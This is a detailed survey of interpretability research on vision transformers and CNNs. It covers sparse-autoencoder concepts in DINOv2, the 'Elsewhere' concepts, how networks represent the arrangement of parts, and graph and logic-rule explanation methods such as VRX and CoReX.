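Each of the 32,000 rows of D is a direction in the 768-dimensional space and a candidate concept. Z holds the codes, which are the strengths of each concept on each token. Codes can't be negative, and only eight concepts are active per token. A token on a rabbit's ear might be 3 times an "ear" concept plus 1.2 times a "fur" concept plus six other weighted concepts. Fel and colleagues trained the dictionary on 1.4 million ImageNet images, and it reconstructs over 88% of the variance in the activations.

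Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder twice can produce two different dictionaries. To reduce this instability, Fel and colleagues required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, and they approximated those activations with 128,000 cluster centres.

A task's linear layer, with weights W, computes Y = AWᵀ. Replacing A with ZD gives

Y ≈ ZW′, where W′ = DWᵀ

The number W′ₖⱼ is the amount that one unit of concept k adds to output j. The importance of the concept is this number times the concept's average code:

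importance of k for j = E(Zₖ) W′ₖⱼ

This is the usual weighted sum of pooled scores, but with learned concepts instead of chosen ones. For a linear layer, several standard attribution methods reduce to the same formula. The sum omits the roughly 12% of variance that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which can still affect the output.

The average also favours concepts that cover a lot of the picture. Suppose one concept has a code of 1 on 200 patches and another has a code of 4 on the 10 patches of an ear. With equal weights, the first contributes five times as much. This is correct for a classifier that averages over patches, but the most important concept isn't necessarily the most distinctive.

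### What each task draws on

Classification uses more of the dictionary than the other two tasks that Fel and colleagues studied, probably because it has many more outputs. For a wide range of ImageNet classes, the top few concepts include the expected objects and parts, and one that the researchers call an "Elsewhere" concept. In a picture of a rabbit, this concept is active on most of the image except the rabbit, but removing the rabbit makes the activation disappear.

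The 50 most important concepts for segmentation, which assigns a class to every patch or pixel, were all active along the edges of things, such as animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. The vectors for these concepts lie close together in the dictionary.

For depth estimation, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most important concepts responded. They describe three families of concepts: perspective cues, such as converging lines; shadows and gradual changes in light; and transitions between fine detail and blur. Many of the 100 concepts had mixed responses. The "shadow" label is uncertain because the filter meant to suppress shadows also removes fine detail, and the third family responds to that filter too.

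Other concepts are active only on certain types of token. Hundreds are active only on registers, and the examples concern lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style, which are properties of the whole image. Registers have no position in the image, so a heatmap over it cannot show these concepts. Only one concept is active exclusively on the class token, and it is active for every image, so it may just identify that token.

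Three more concepts are weakly active throughout the dataset and indicate that a token is at the left, right or bottom of the frame. They are exceptions to the assumption that each concept is rarely active. They describe the position of a single token, not the relative position of two things.

These findings differ in how much counting is behind them.

| Concepts | Counted or measured | Judged from examples |
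|---|---|---|
| "Elsewhere" | Rank among the top three for several classes | The pattern itself, shown for rabbit, fox and cat |
| Borders | The 50 most important for segmentation | That all 50 follow contours |
| Depth cues | Responses of 100 concepts to five image changes | The names of the three families |
| Register-only | Hundreds, over 1.4 million images | Lighting, blur, style |
| Frame position | Three that are active across the dataset | Left, right, bottom |

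There is good evidence that register-only concepts exist, but no count of how many concern lighting. "Elsewhere" concepts are the most striking result and the least quantified. Fel and colleagues say they are common across classes but do not give a number.

### Why an "Elsewhere" heatmap misleads

If a rabbit is sitting on grass, the heatmap of its "Elsewhere" concept highlights the grass. The heatmap only marks the tokens on which the concept is active. Because a transformer mixes information between patches, a token at a grassy position can contain information about a nearby rabbit. The heatmap therefore doesn't establish that the classifier uses grass to recognize rabbits, though a user would reasonably conclude that from it.

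Fel and colleagues tested this with RISE, an attribution method based on random masks. They made 8,000 masked copies of a picture and recorded how active the concept was in each. A pixel's score is the concept's average activity over the copies in which that pixel was visible. The animal's pixels scored highest, even though the concept was active everywhere except on the animal.

The test shows that the concept depends on the animal, but the background may matter too. Random masks rarely hide all of the grass at once, so a concept that needed both a rabbit and some grass could produce much the same map. Putting the same rabbit on a new background would be a better test. Masking also measures only what activates the concept. The importance formula measures the concept's effect on the prediction, but only as an average contribution to a score, and the predicted class might not change if a concept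 with a large contribution were removed.

Fel and colleagues summarize the concept as "not the object, but the object exists" and call it a learned negation. The negation applies to the patch, since the object is present in the image. It differs from encoded absence, where the lack of something in the whole image counts as evidence. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence over many tokens makes classification more robust when something hides part of the object. This is plausible for a classifier that averages over patches, but they did not test it.

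### Could the dictionary create the pattern?

In an "Elsewhere" map, the concept is active on distant background and inactive on the object. The dictionary is unlikely to have created the background activity. Its encoder processes one token at a time, so DINOv2 must have carried information from the object to the background.

The second fact is less certain. Suppose every token, including those on the rabbit, contains the information that there is a rabbit somewhere in the picture. On the grass, an entry for this is useful and gets one of the eight places. On the rabbit, entries for ears and rabbit fur already imply it, so the encoder can save a place by leaving the general entry out. The map would then be blank on the rabbit even if DINOv2 represented no negation.

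*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports this kind of omission in language models. Entries for a word's first letter failed to activate on some words with that letter, and entries for more specific words activated instead. This happened more often in larger and sparser dictionaries, and one with 32,000 entries and eight active is both. One could check by training a linear classifier on background tokens to detect a rabbit elsewhere in the picture, then applying it to the rabbit's own tokens. If it responded just as strongly there, the omission would probably come from the dictionary.

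There is also direct evidence that dictionary concepts for DINOv2 leave holes in the objects they cover. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the usual training objective adds up errors token by token, so shuffling an image's patches would not change it. Nothing in training therefore favours a concept that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. The paper's alternative (Fel is a co-author) first predicts part of each token's code from the neighbouring patches and then encodes what is left.

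Mencattini and colleagues compared the best entry for each annotated class with a linear classifier trained to detect that class. With one common type of sparse autoencoder, the best standard entry reached 57.5% of the linear classifier's F1 score, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, and the spatial version reached 65.4%. Even the better dictionary misses a good deal that a linear classifier can recover from the activations. The spatial version reconstructs the activations less well, mostly in the fine detail, but Mencattini and colleagues argue that a closer reconstruction does not mean more meaningful entries. If they are right, the 88% figure is weak evidence that the 32,000 entries are the right ones. They also found that standard dictionaries contain too many entries that change sharply from patch to patch, which might make borders look more prominent than they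 are in the model.

In CLIP, a concept can be most active away from the image patches that cause its activity. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traces the activity of individual concepts back to the input patches that caused it. A concept that the researchers named "despair" was most active on a patch of floor, but the cause was some spilled pills together with a frowning face. When the researchers added patches to a blank image one at a time, adding them in order of traced influence restored a concept's activity much better than adding them in order of where the concept was most active.

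Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 concepts in each layer and counted those whose location didn't match their cause. They found few before layer 9, but about 14% in layer 22. They judged these by hand, which they admit is subjective, and their category is broader than "Elsewhere". Still, heatmaps that point to the wrong place seem fairly common in late layers and not peculiar to DINOv2.

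### Directions or regions

The dictionary rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large, nearly perpendicular set. Fel and colleagues came to doubt it because of their own results. Many entries point in similar directions, more than would if the vectors were random. Some form opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. The three position concepts are almost always active. The tokens of a single image also vary smoothly from one region to the next, even after the researchers subtract position information.

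Under the Minkowski representation hypothesis, a token is a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few landmark points, or archetypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A token on a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. On this view, a concept is a landmark or the region around it, and moving an activation further in the same direction eventually stops making it more rabbit-like. The idea suits transformers because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. The name comes from geometry, where this kind of sum is called a Minkowski sum.

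Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and two of the tests are hard to interpret. In one, ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens with lower error than the sparse autoencoder did, but archetypes chosen for one image have an advantage over a dictionary shared across 1.4 million images. In the other, points on a straight line between two tokens were far from any real token, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close. The researchers count this as support for their hypothesis, which places tokens in a Minkowski sum of convex regions. However, such a sum is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits the hypothesis only if the two tokens use different sets of landmarks, or if real tokens are very sparse in the region.

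If the hypothesis is true, the correct list of concepts would also be harder to find. One layer's activations can usually be split into mixtures in many ways, so they aren't enough to identify the correct list. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow the choice.

### How many concepts are parts?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closest to a census of these concepts. The researchers annotated about 6,600 dictionary entries by hand, 200 per layer, from CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They sorted the entries into eleven categories: line, shape, colour, texture, semantic, object, background, positional, miscellaneous, polysemantic (several unrelated meanings) and uninterpretable. Colours and lines dominate the early layers, and objects become more common later.

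This still doesn't answer the question, because "object" includes the sky, a dog and a dog's nose. There is also no category for relations, and "positional" means a fixed place in the frame, whatever the picture shows. A few entries do come close to relations. One is active on the left side of an object, and some in the middle layers respond to the narrow space between two objects or to vanishing points. Raters found the middle layers harder to interpret than the early and late ones, so some relational entries may have ended up under "miscellaneous" or "uninterpretable".

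The same researchers also tested whether the model's decisions depend on particular dictionary entries. They picked seven ImageNet classes for which networks are known to use misleading evidence, such as graffiti for freight cars, bird feeders for hummingbirds and water jets for fireboats, and switched off one entry in each class. Overall accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%, but the model became better at telling real members of the class from pictures with only the misleading item. Its score on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. This is stronger evidence that the model uses these concepts than an importance score would be, and the concepts are not parts of the object.

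Smaller studies add examples of non-part concepts but don't report how many they found. The dictionary entries in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) include blond hair, land and water backgrounds, and images with printed words.

### Concepts without a word

Each entry in a dictionary is a vector that still needs a name. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao et al., 2026) automates the naming for a dictionary of 8,192 concepts learned from CLIP's patches. It compares each entry with CLIP's text vectors for a large list of words and chooses the word with the highest cosine similarity.

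This works for general concepts but not for specific ones, so they first look for parents. One concept is the parent of another if it is active on nearly all the patches where the other is active. They then add the parent's vector to the child's before looking for a word. "Turtle" can be the parent of both "turtle shell" and "leatherback turtle", so the link does not distinguish a part from a kind. The link isn't spatial either, since both concepts must be active on the same patch.

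Classifying images from the dictionary's concepts is about as accurate as using CLIP's features directly. A linear classifier on the concepts got 78.9% of ImageNet images right, against 80.2% for one on CLIP's features, and was slightly better on the scene dataset Places365 (55.4% against 55.1%). In a study of about 1,000 concepts, users rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent. The concepts' names are weaker. They were closer to people's own descriptions than names drawn at random from the same set, but that is an easy test to pass, and Wittenmayer and colleagues agree that naming needs more work.

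A more basic problem is that a search for the closest word always returns one, even if none fits. A border concept might get the name of whatever object its edges usually belong to, with nothing to warn the user. A minimum cosine similarity would help, but CLIP's scores are hardly reliable enough to set that threshold with confidence. Evaluation can also hide the problem. One CFM measure is how well a concept overlaps with an annotated part or region, and a concept for soft lighting would score badly on it even if it were consistent.

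Some dictionary entries may be impossible to name. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, treat entries only as candidate features, because some may be useful to the model without matching any human category, while others are mixtures or fragments. Pictures can sometimes be used instead of names. For curve detectors, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* plots an entry's activity against the angle of a curve, which is more precise than any name. For many other entries, the patches with the highest activity showed a clearer pattern than the annotators could put into words.

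Those patches would be the wrong illustration of an "Elsewhere" concept, because they would all be grass. Fel and colleagues had to invent the name, with help from David Bau of Network Dissection. A user who reads "Elsewhere: 0.7" will not understand it without an explanation. The shortest accurate description is probably "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not in this patch", which relates a patch to the rest of the image.

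## How vision networks represent the arrangement of parts

The "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 relate a patch to an object in another part of the image, but they contain no information about how that object's parts fit together. It makes sense to check whether networks use this arrangement before asking how an explanation could describe it, because they may not need it for many photographs.

### How far small patches go

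In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that can't use layout beyond a small patch. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace most of the 3-by-3 ones. Each position in its last layer therefore depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. A linear classifier turns the features of each square into evidence for every class, and the network averages this evidence over the image. With 33-pixel squares, the correct class was among the top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

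For most ImageNet photographs, small fragments in any order are enough to get the classification roughly right. Some of these fragments aren't part of the object. BagNets recognise the tench, a large fish, largely by fingers in front of a greenish background, because the photographs usually show someone holding the fish. BagNets add up the evidence from each fragment, so five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one. The arrangement within each fragment still matters, and a fragment 33 pixels square can hold the whole head of a small bird.

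Other networks may still use arrangement, even if the task does not strictly require it. To check this, Brendel and Bethge ran two tests on ordinary networks. In one, they scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. But the algorithm preserves correlations between VGG-16's own features, which gave VGG-16 an advantage, and it does not work for ResNets.

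In the other test, they masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. If the parts contribute independently, the joint loss of evidence equals the sum of the separate losses. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper networks. The joint loss can differ from the sum even when the arrangement of parts doesn't matter. For example, if either eye is enough to identify a cat, masking both eyes removes more evidence than the sum of the separate losses, wherever the eyes are.

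### Same pieces, different whole

Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested arrangement more directly in 2022 with silhouettes of objects. They cut each silhouette along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, according to Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. The study's published data (Baker, 2022) cover whole, fragmented and these rejoined, or "Frankenstein", silhouettes. The Frankenstein silhouettes confused people but not the convolutional networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. If a network's output doesn't change when the arrangement does, its decision doesn't depend on that arrangement, even if its activations encode it.

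Earlier experiments suggested the same thing. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concluded that such networks encode edges and the relations between neighbouring edges, but not how these fit together as a whole. As *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* recounts, part of the evidence came from tests in which researchers scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly.

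However, the Frankenstein test could make a network that depends on vertical order appear insensitive to arrangement, because the flip turns an animal's legs to face the wrong way but leaves them below its head. Doshi and colleagues add that the flip changes nothing in a symmetric shape and that silhouettes can hide subtle differences.

Their own test uses visual anagrams, which are sets of picture pieces that show one object in one order and a different object in another. They generated the pieces with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many steps. At each step the model makes one prediction for the pieces in the order that should show, for example, a wolf, and another for the order that should show an elephant. Adding the predictions pushes the same 16 square pieces towards both pictures. An anagram is a coherent picture in both orders, unlike a shuffled photograph.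 The dataset has 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal, painted in black on grey.

A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both images correctly. A model that ignores the order of the pieces classifies both images the same way and scores zero. Random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. The table shows four of the 86 models.

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
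|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captioned images | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and the best models scored nearly as high as people. Since the two images in a pair differ only in the order of the pieces, a high score means the model's output depends on their arrangement. The older finding that networks are insensitive to arrangement therefore doesn't hold for all current models.

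The two ViT-B/16 models have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy, so most of the difference between them must come from training. Some of that difference may be unrelated to arrangement. SigLIP's captioned images probably include many paintings, which would help it with painted animals in general. We can't tell from the score whether a model misses the arrangement or is just bad at grey paintings.

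A comparison of activations partly fills this gap. In the late layers of EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained on captions, two wolves made from different pieces produced more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In ResNet-50, right through to the last layer, sharing pieces made activations more similar than sharing a category did.

Training on stylized images and adversarial training both had little or no effect on the configural shape score, even though training on stylized images greatly increases shape bias. A network can evidently rely less on texture without becoming more sensitive to how parts are arranged.

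It is less clear how much of the layout a high-scoring model uses. Rearranging the pieces also changes the contours where they meet, and a model might recognise the animal from those contours alone. BagNet-33's low score is evidence that a model can't do this using only very small regions. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide, so a model could still recognise a head formed by two neighbouring pieces and ignore the rest of the animal.

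To see how DINOv2 combines the pieces, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between patches. When each patch in a middle layer could draw only on patches up to two steps away, the configural shape score fell sharply. When it could draw only on more distant patches, the score barely changed. The low-scoring ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range attention. However, the short-range intervention removes more than the links between pieces. Two steps are 28 pixels, so it also cuts the links between opposite ends of a single piece and all other long-range information.

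### Windows above wheels

A convolutional network can encode a spatial relation between parts in the weights that connect one layer to the next. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, a car detector in InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). This unit, somewhat past the middle of the network, combines features from earlier layers and responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes the circuit as three filters, for windows, wheels and car bodies.

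Write s_k(p) for the strength of feature k at position p, as before, and d for a step away from p. The unit's activation is

a(p) = max(0, sum over k and d of w_k(d) s_k(p + d) − b)

Each feature has a separate weight for each step d, and b is a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers and b = 0, that a window adds 2 in the upper half of the field and subtracts 1 in the lower half, while a wheel does the reverse. A normal car gives 2 + 2 = 4. A car with its windows and wheels swapped gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the formula turns into 0. As with the swapped face, pooled scores for "window" and "wheel" would be the same for both cars, but the formula distinguishes them because the weights in w depend on position.

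A unit of this kind can detect whether two parts touch, which a weighted sum over the whole image can't do. For example, a unit can add 1 for a nose in one cell and 1 for a mouth in the next cell to the right, and output a positive value only if the sum exceeds the threshold b = 1.5, which requires both parts. The network applies this threshold at every position before it pools, so the pooled score is positive if the image contains a touching pair in this order and zero otherwise. A second unit can detect the opposite order.

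The weights are good evidence of what the car unit computes, since we can use them to predict how it will respond. They do not show how much the final classification depends on the unit. In the example, wheels without windows would still score 2, so an image with the wrong layout could activate the unit if enough of its parts were in the right place.

Olah and colleagues also found that the next layer has no comparable car unit. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Someone labeling individual units could therefore label one "car" in the earlier layer but not in the next, and would find no unit for "windows above wheels" separate from "car" in either layer.

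Intermediate features can also contain spatial information that the network itself may not use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, clustered the features of VGG-16 and found clusters that matched parts of vehicles. They then combined votes from several clusters to locate each part. When other objects hid much of the vehicle, this method outperformed deep networks trained to detect the parts. Because the researchers added the voting model themselves, its success shows that the spatial information can be recovered from VGG-16's features but doesn't show that VGG-16 uses it to classify images.

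### Comparing two objects

Transformers can compare distant patches directly. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how transformers do this when judging whether two objects have the same shape and colour, a simpler relation than most spatial ones. They fine-tuned several pretrained transformers on synthetic images, and those based on CLIP and DINOv2 got at least 97% of test images right.

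In CLIP, attention in the early layers stays mostly within each object, which Lepori and colleagues call the perceptual stage. The relational stage begins around the middle of the network, where patches of one object attend to patches of the other.

To test what the early layers contribute, the researchers copied only the colour component of an object's activations from one image into another. When this made the colours of two otherwise identical objects match, the model's answer changed from "different" to "same". The comparison also worked with sums of two colour components, so it wasn't limited to colours the model had seen, but it failed with random vectors.

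In a harder task, each image contained two pairs of objects, and the model had to classify whether both pairs showed the same relation. Two matching pairs counted as "same", and so did two mismatched pairs. The task therefore requires working out whether each pair matches before comparing the two. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict whether a pair matched, and it was almost perfect from layer 5 onwards. They then added the classifier's "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair. At layer 5, this made the model treat the pair as mismatched. In deeper layers the same change mostly failed, even though the classifiers there were just as accurate.

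The judgement could thus be decoded from all the later layers, but altering it reliably changed the output in only one of them. In the others, the network had probably already copied the result elsewhere. After layer 6, the object patches sent nearly all their attention to background patches, which may hold the information from then on. An explanation based only on the linear classifier would treat "same" and "different" as being as important in one late layer as in any other.

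These models were trained specifically to compare objects, so the experiment shows what transformers can learn, not what an ordinary classifier does. One of them, a transformer without pretraining, stayed at chance on the two-pair task until the researchers added training terms for both stages, which raised its test accuracy to 94.1%. On new combinations of familiar shapes and colours, its accuracy was only 77.4%.

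### Which patches belong together

An image with two cars has several wheels, and "wheel below window" describes a car only if both parts belong to the same one. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained transformers encode this kind of binding without any training in it. They took pairs of patches from annotated photographs and trained small classifiers on the activations x and y to predict whether the patches lay on the same object. The most successful used a product of the two:

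score = xᵀ W y + b

This got 90.2% of pairs right for DINOv2-Large and 82.9% for CLIP, but only 76.3% for MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches. Always answering "different" would get 72.6% right.

A classifier that added a score for x to a score for y did much worse. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network encodes the relation in a quadratic form, like the products in attention. But an additive classifier would do poorly with any encoding of the relation, for the same reason that no sum of separate scores could distinguish touching noses and mouths from distant ones.

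The researchers also altered the signal at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They took the component that the classifier had identified and shuffled it among the patches of an image. A measure of how well the model's features could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's training loss increased. Replacing each patch's component with the average for its true object raised the measure to 37.0%. Changing the signal therefore changes the model's outputs, although the shuffling may also have disturbed other information in the same directions. Li and colleagues do not claim a causal link between binding and performance on tasks.

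The signal is also weaker for distant patches. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a similar classifier joined two patches of the same object at distance d, and fitted the results with

P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on the photo collection COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches, with λ of about 5.5 patches. Singal notes that some decay is expected because neighbouring patches look alike. The level at which the decay stops, c, is more informative, and he finds that it mostly reflects class. The classifier was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Simple similarity between activations accounted for less than half of that gap.

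Binding is therefore least reliable where an explanation most needs it, for example when two similar cars are side by side. It also does not capture how parts are arranged. The classifier joined a handle to its mug as readily as it joined two patches of the mug, but the joined pair does not show which side the handle is on. Singal decoded the signal without altering it, so these results show what the models represent but not whether they use it.

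### Training a network to name relations

Relations such as "under" and "behind" are closer to what a user would want to read. Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024), in *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations Between Objects?*, trained transformers to predict these relations from a photograph with two objects marked. In everyday language, people say "boy in snow" when the boy is standing on it, so the researchers wrote strict definitions and relabelled 7,254 examples by hand.

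The standard baseline for this task is a model that receives only the coordinates of the boxes around the two objects. No earlier method that used the image had convincingly beaten it, but RelatiViT, the best new design, did. RelatiViT gives one transformer the whole photograph and two masked copies, each showing one of the objects, and all the patches can exchange information.

RelatiViT shows that a transformer can learn to output spatial relations, but training on relation labels may have created this ability. The result therefore doesn't establish that a pretrained classifier already encodes "under", let alone uses it. The coordinate baseline also matters for explanation methods, because a classifier trained on a network's activations may predict "above" using only each object's position in the frame, which DINOv2's activations are known to contain.

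### Relations without a direction of their own

Most of the methods discussed so far look for one unit or direction per concept. This can work for relations, as it did for "same" and "different" at layer 5 of the CLIP model. But other relations in these experiments have no such direction, because "windows above wheels" is a pattern of weights and "same object" depends on two patches at once.

The second case is a particular problem for sparse autoencoders that encode one patch at a time. Suppose a network marks the patches of one car with (1, 0) and those of another with (0, 1). The dot product of two marks is 1 within a car and 0 between cars, so later layers can tell which patches belong together. But neither number means "same object", and the marks could be swapped in the next photograph. A dictionary might contain an entry for each mark, but the most active patches for each entry would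 show unrelated objects. Averaging over positions also loses the grouping, because two cars of equal size always give (0.5, 0.5).

TCAV keeps a weight for every position, but its classifier is still a sum, so it can't multiply two marks either. It could succeed in a later layer if the network has already made the comparison and stored the result. Failing to find a direction for "same object" or "window above wheel" therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the relation, which may be stored in another layer or in a form other than a direction. A better test is to change the arrangement in the image and check whether the output changes, which works without knowing where the relation is stored.

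## Explanation methods that state spatial relations

Some explanation methods can state spatial relations, such as "the spout is right of the handle". One way is to train a surrogate, a simpler and more readable model that copies the network's outputs, and to give it the positions of the parts. Another is to build relations into the classifier itself. The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. But a surrogate can match every output while computing it differently, so a relation in its rules may play no role in the network.

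### Patches as a graph

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, represent a photograph as a graph of its parts. Their method, VRX, finds the parts with a modified version of ACE, which groups similar image segments. When they ran ACE on only 50 photographs of ambulances, the top concepts fell mostly on the background. VRX therefore first computes a heatmap for the class, blacks out everything below a threshold and searches only the rest. This filter is meant to keep the foreground, so it removes scene context except where the heatmap marks it as important.

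VRX keeps the top few concepts for each class, four in the main examples. For a fire engine they are the grill, the bumper, the wheels and the ladder. VRX cuts a new photograph into segments and looks for those that match each concept. Each concept becomes a node in a graph. The node's features are the activations of the matching segment, or a constant placeholder if VRX finds no match. VRX builds one such graph for every candidate class, so a picture of a fire engine also gets an ambulance graph and a school bus graph.

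Each pair of nodes has an edge in both directions. The edge from concept j to concept i starts with the coordinates of both segments, p_ji = (x_j, y_j, x_i, y_i). It also has a trainable weight e_ji, which differs between classes and controls how much information flows from j to i. A graph network then updates the features f_i of each concept in three rounds:

new f_i = W₁ f_i + sum over j of W₃ [e_ji W₂ f_j, p_ji]

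new p_ji = W₄ p_ji

The square brackets join two lists of numbers into one, and the W's are learned matrices. After the last round each of the four nodes has 32 numbers and each of the twelve edges has five, which makes 188 numbers per class. A final layer turns these into a score for every class. Ge and colleagues train the whole surrogate, G, to copy the classifier, F, by minimizing

loss = ‖σ(G(h)) − σ(F(I))‖₁

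where I is the image, h is its set of graphs, σ normalizes the outputs, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. During training they also mask one of the detected concepts at random, so the surrogate has to copy how the classifier reacts to a missing part.

To explain a prediction, VRX multiplies each of the 188 numbers by the derivative of the class score with respect to that number. It adds up these products for each node to get the concept's contribution, and for each edge to get the relation's contribution. The user sees coloured arrows between the parts. An arrow can show that the positions of the wheels and the ladder counted in favour of "fire engine", but not whether this was because the wheels are below the ladder, near it or low in the frame.

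The update rule makes the arrows harder to interpret than they look. If the edges follow the rule exactly, their values are still weighted sums of the four coordinates, and a weighted sum of positions can't show whether two parts touch. The nodes can combine positions in more complicated ways, because each round applies a threshold to the nodes after adding the incoming information, but VRX would then attribute the result to a concept, not a relation.

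### Replacing patches and moving them

Ge and colleagues tested whether these explanations hold for the original classifier, Xception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In one example, Xception misclassified a fire engine as an ambulance, and VRX gave the wheels a negative contribution to "fire engine". When they replaced the wheels with high-contribution wheels from another fire engine, Xception classified the image correctly. Random patches in the same place didn't correct the error, and neither did replacing the grill or bumper with an equally good one.

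They repeated this on 119 images that Xception had misclassified. The table shows how many were still misclassified after each kind of edit, grouped by whether VRX attributed the error to the concepts, the structure or both.

| | Total wrong | Concepts | Structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 119 | 5 | 6 | 108 |
| Random patches | 117 | 5 | 6 | 106 |
| Good concepts replaced by other good ones | 115 | 5 | 6 | 104 |
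| Edits guided by VRX | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The guided edits corrected 114 of the 119 errors, which is good evidence that VRX finds patches that affect Xception's predictions. It is much weaker evidence about relations, because VRX attributed only six errors to structure alone, and the edits that Ge and colleagues describe replace or delete a patch, which changes what is in the picture. The controls also don't show whether VRX was needed, since a heatmap might have pointed to the same weak patch.

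In another experiment, Ge and colleagues did change the arrangement, moving a fire engine's wheels from the bottom of the picture to the sky. The contributions of all the edges between the wheels and the other parts fell, and a second example gave similar results. VRX is therefore sensitive to the move, as expected, because its input includes the coordinates. Judging the explanation requires knowing whether Xception's own "fire engine" score fell by a similar amount, but Ge and colleagues discuss only the change in VRX's scores.

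They also used VRX to diagnose a flawed classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on toy vehicles, with every bus in one pose, every military vehicle in another and every tank in a third, then tested it on each class in all three poses. It got 50% right. In most of the errors they examined, the concepts counted toward the correct class and the relations counted against it, according to VRX. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose had no effect. The diagnosis was useful, but a new pose changes how each part looks as well as where it is, so the improvement doesn't prove that the network had learned the wrong relations.

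He, Shen and colleagues (2024) followed up with *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, in which people edit the concept graph of a class. The researchers trained a new graph network on the edited graphs and then trained the classifier to imitate it. For three easily confused aircraft carriers, accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.74, from 0.71 to 0.76 and from 0.59 to 0.66. The same procedure with unedited graphs gave no improvement. With 70 test images per class, these gains amount to about twelve more correctly classified images in total. The largest gain was for the only carrier whose graph edges the editors left unchanged. They only replaced one of its concepts, the edge of the deck, with the hull number.

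### Rules about polygons

A coloured arrow doesn't name a relation, but a logical rule can. CoReX, from Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, produces rules such as this one:

teapot(A) if right_of(spout in A, handle in A)

The method treats every filter in the last convolutional layer as a potential concept. To find where a filter mattered in an image, it starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

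R_i = sum over j of [a_i w_ij / (sum over i of a_i w_ij)] R_j

The a's are activations and the w's are weights. Setting all but one of the layer's filters to zero during this pass gives a relevance map for that filter. A person can then look at the images in which the filter was most relevant and name it, for example "spout".

CoReX keeps the filters whose relevance exceeds a threshold and draws polygons around their relevant regions. An ordinary geometry library computes whether one polygon contains or touches another, in which of eight directions one lies from the other, and roughly how far apart they are. CoReX writes each result as a logical fact and records whether each concept counted for or against the class.

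Inductive logic programming turns these facts into rules. Finzel and colleagues mainly use a program called Aleph, which picks one image that the network assigned to the class and forms the most specific rule that fits it, listing everything known about the image. It then looks for a shorter version that covers many other images of the class and few or none outside it. Aleph removes the images that the rule covers and repeats the process with one of the remaining images until none are left. An image counts as a teapot if the network classified it as one, even wrongly, because the rules are meant to describe the network.

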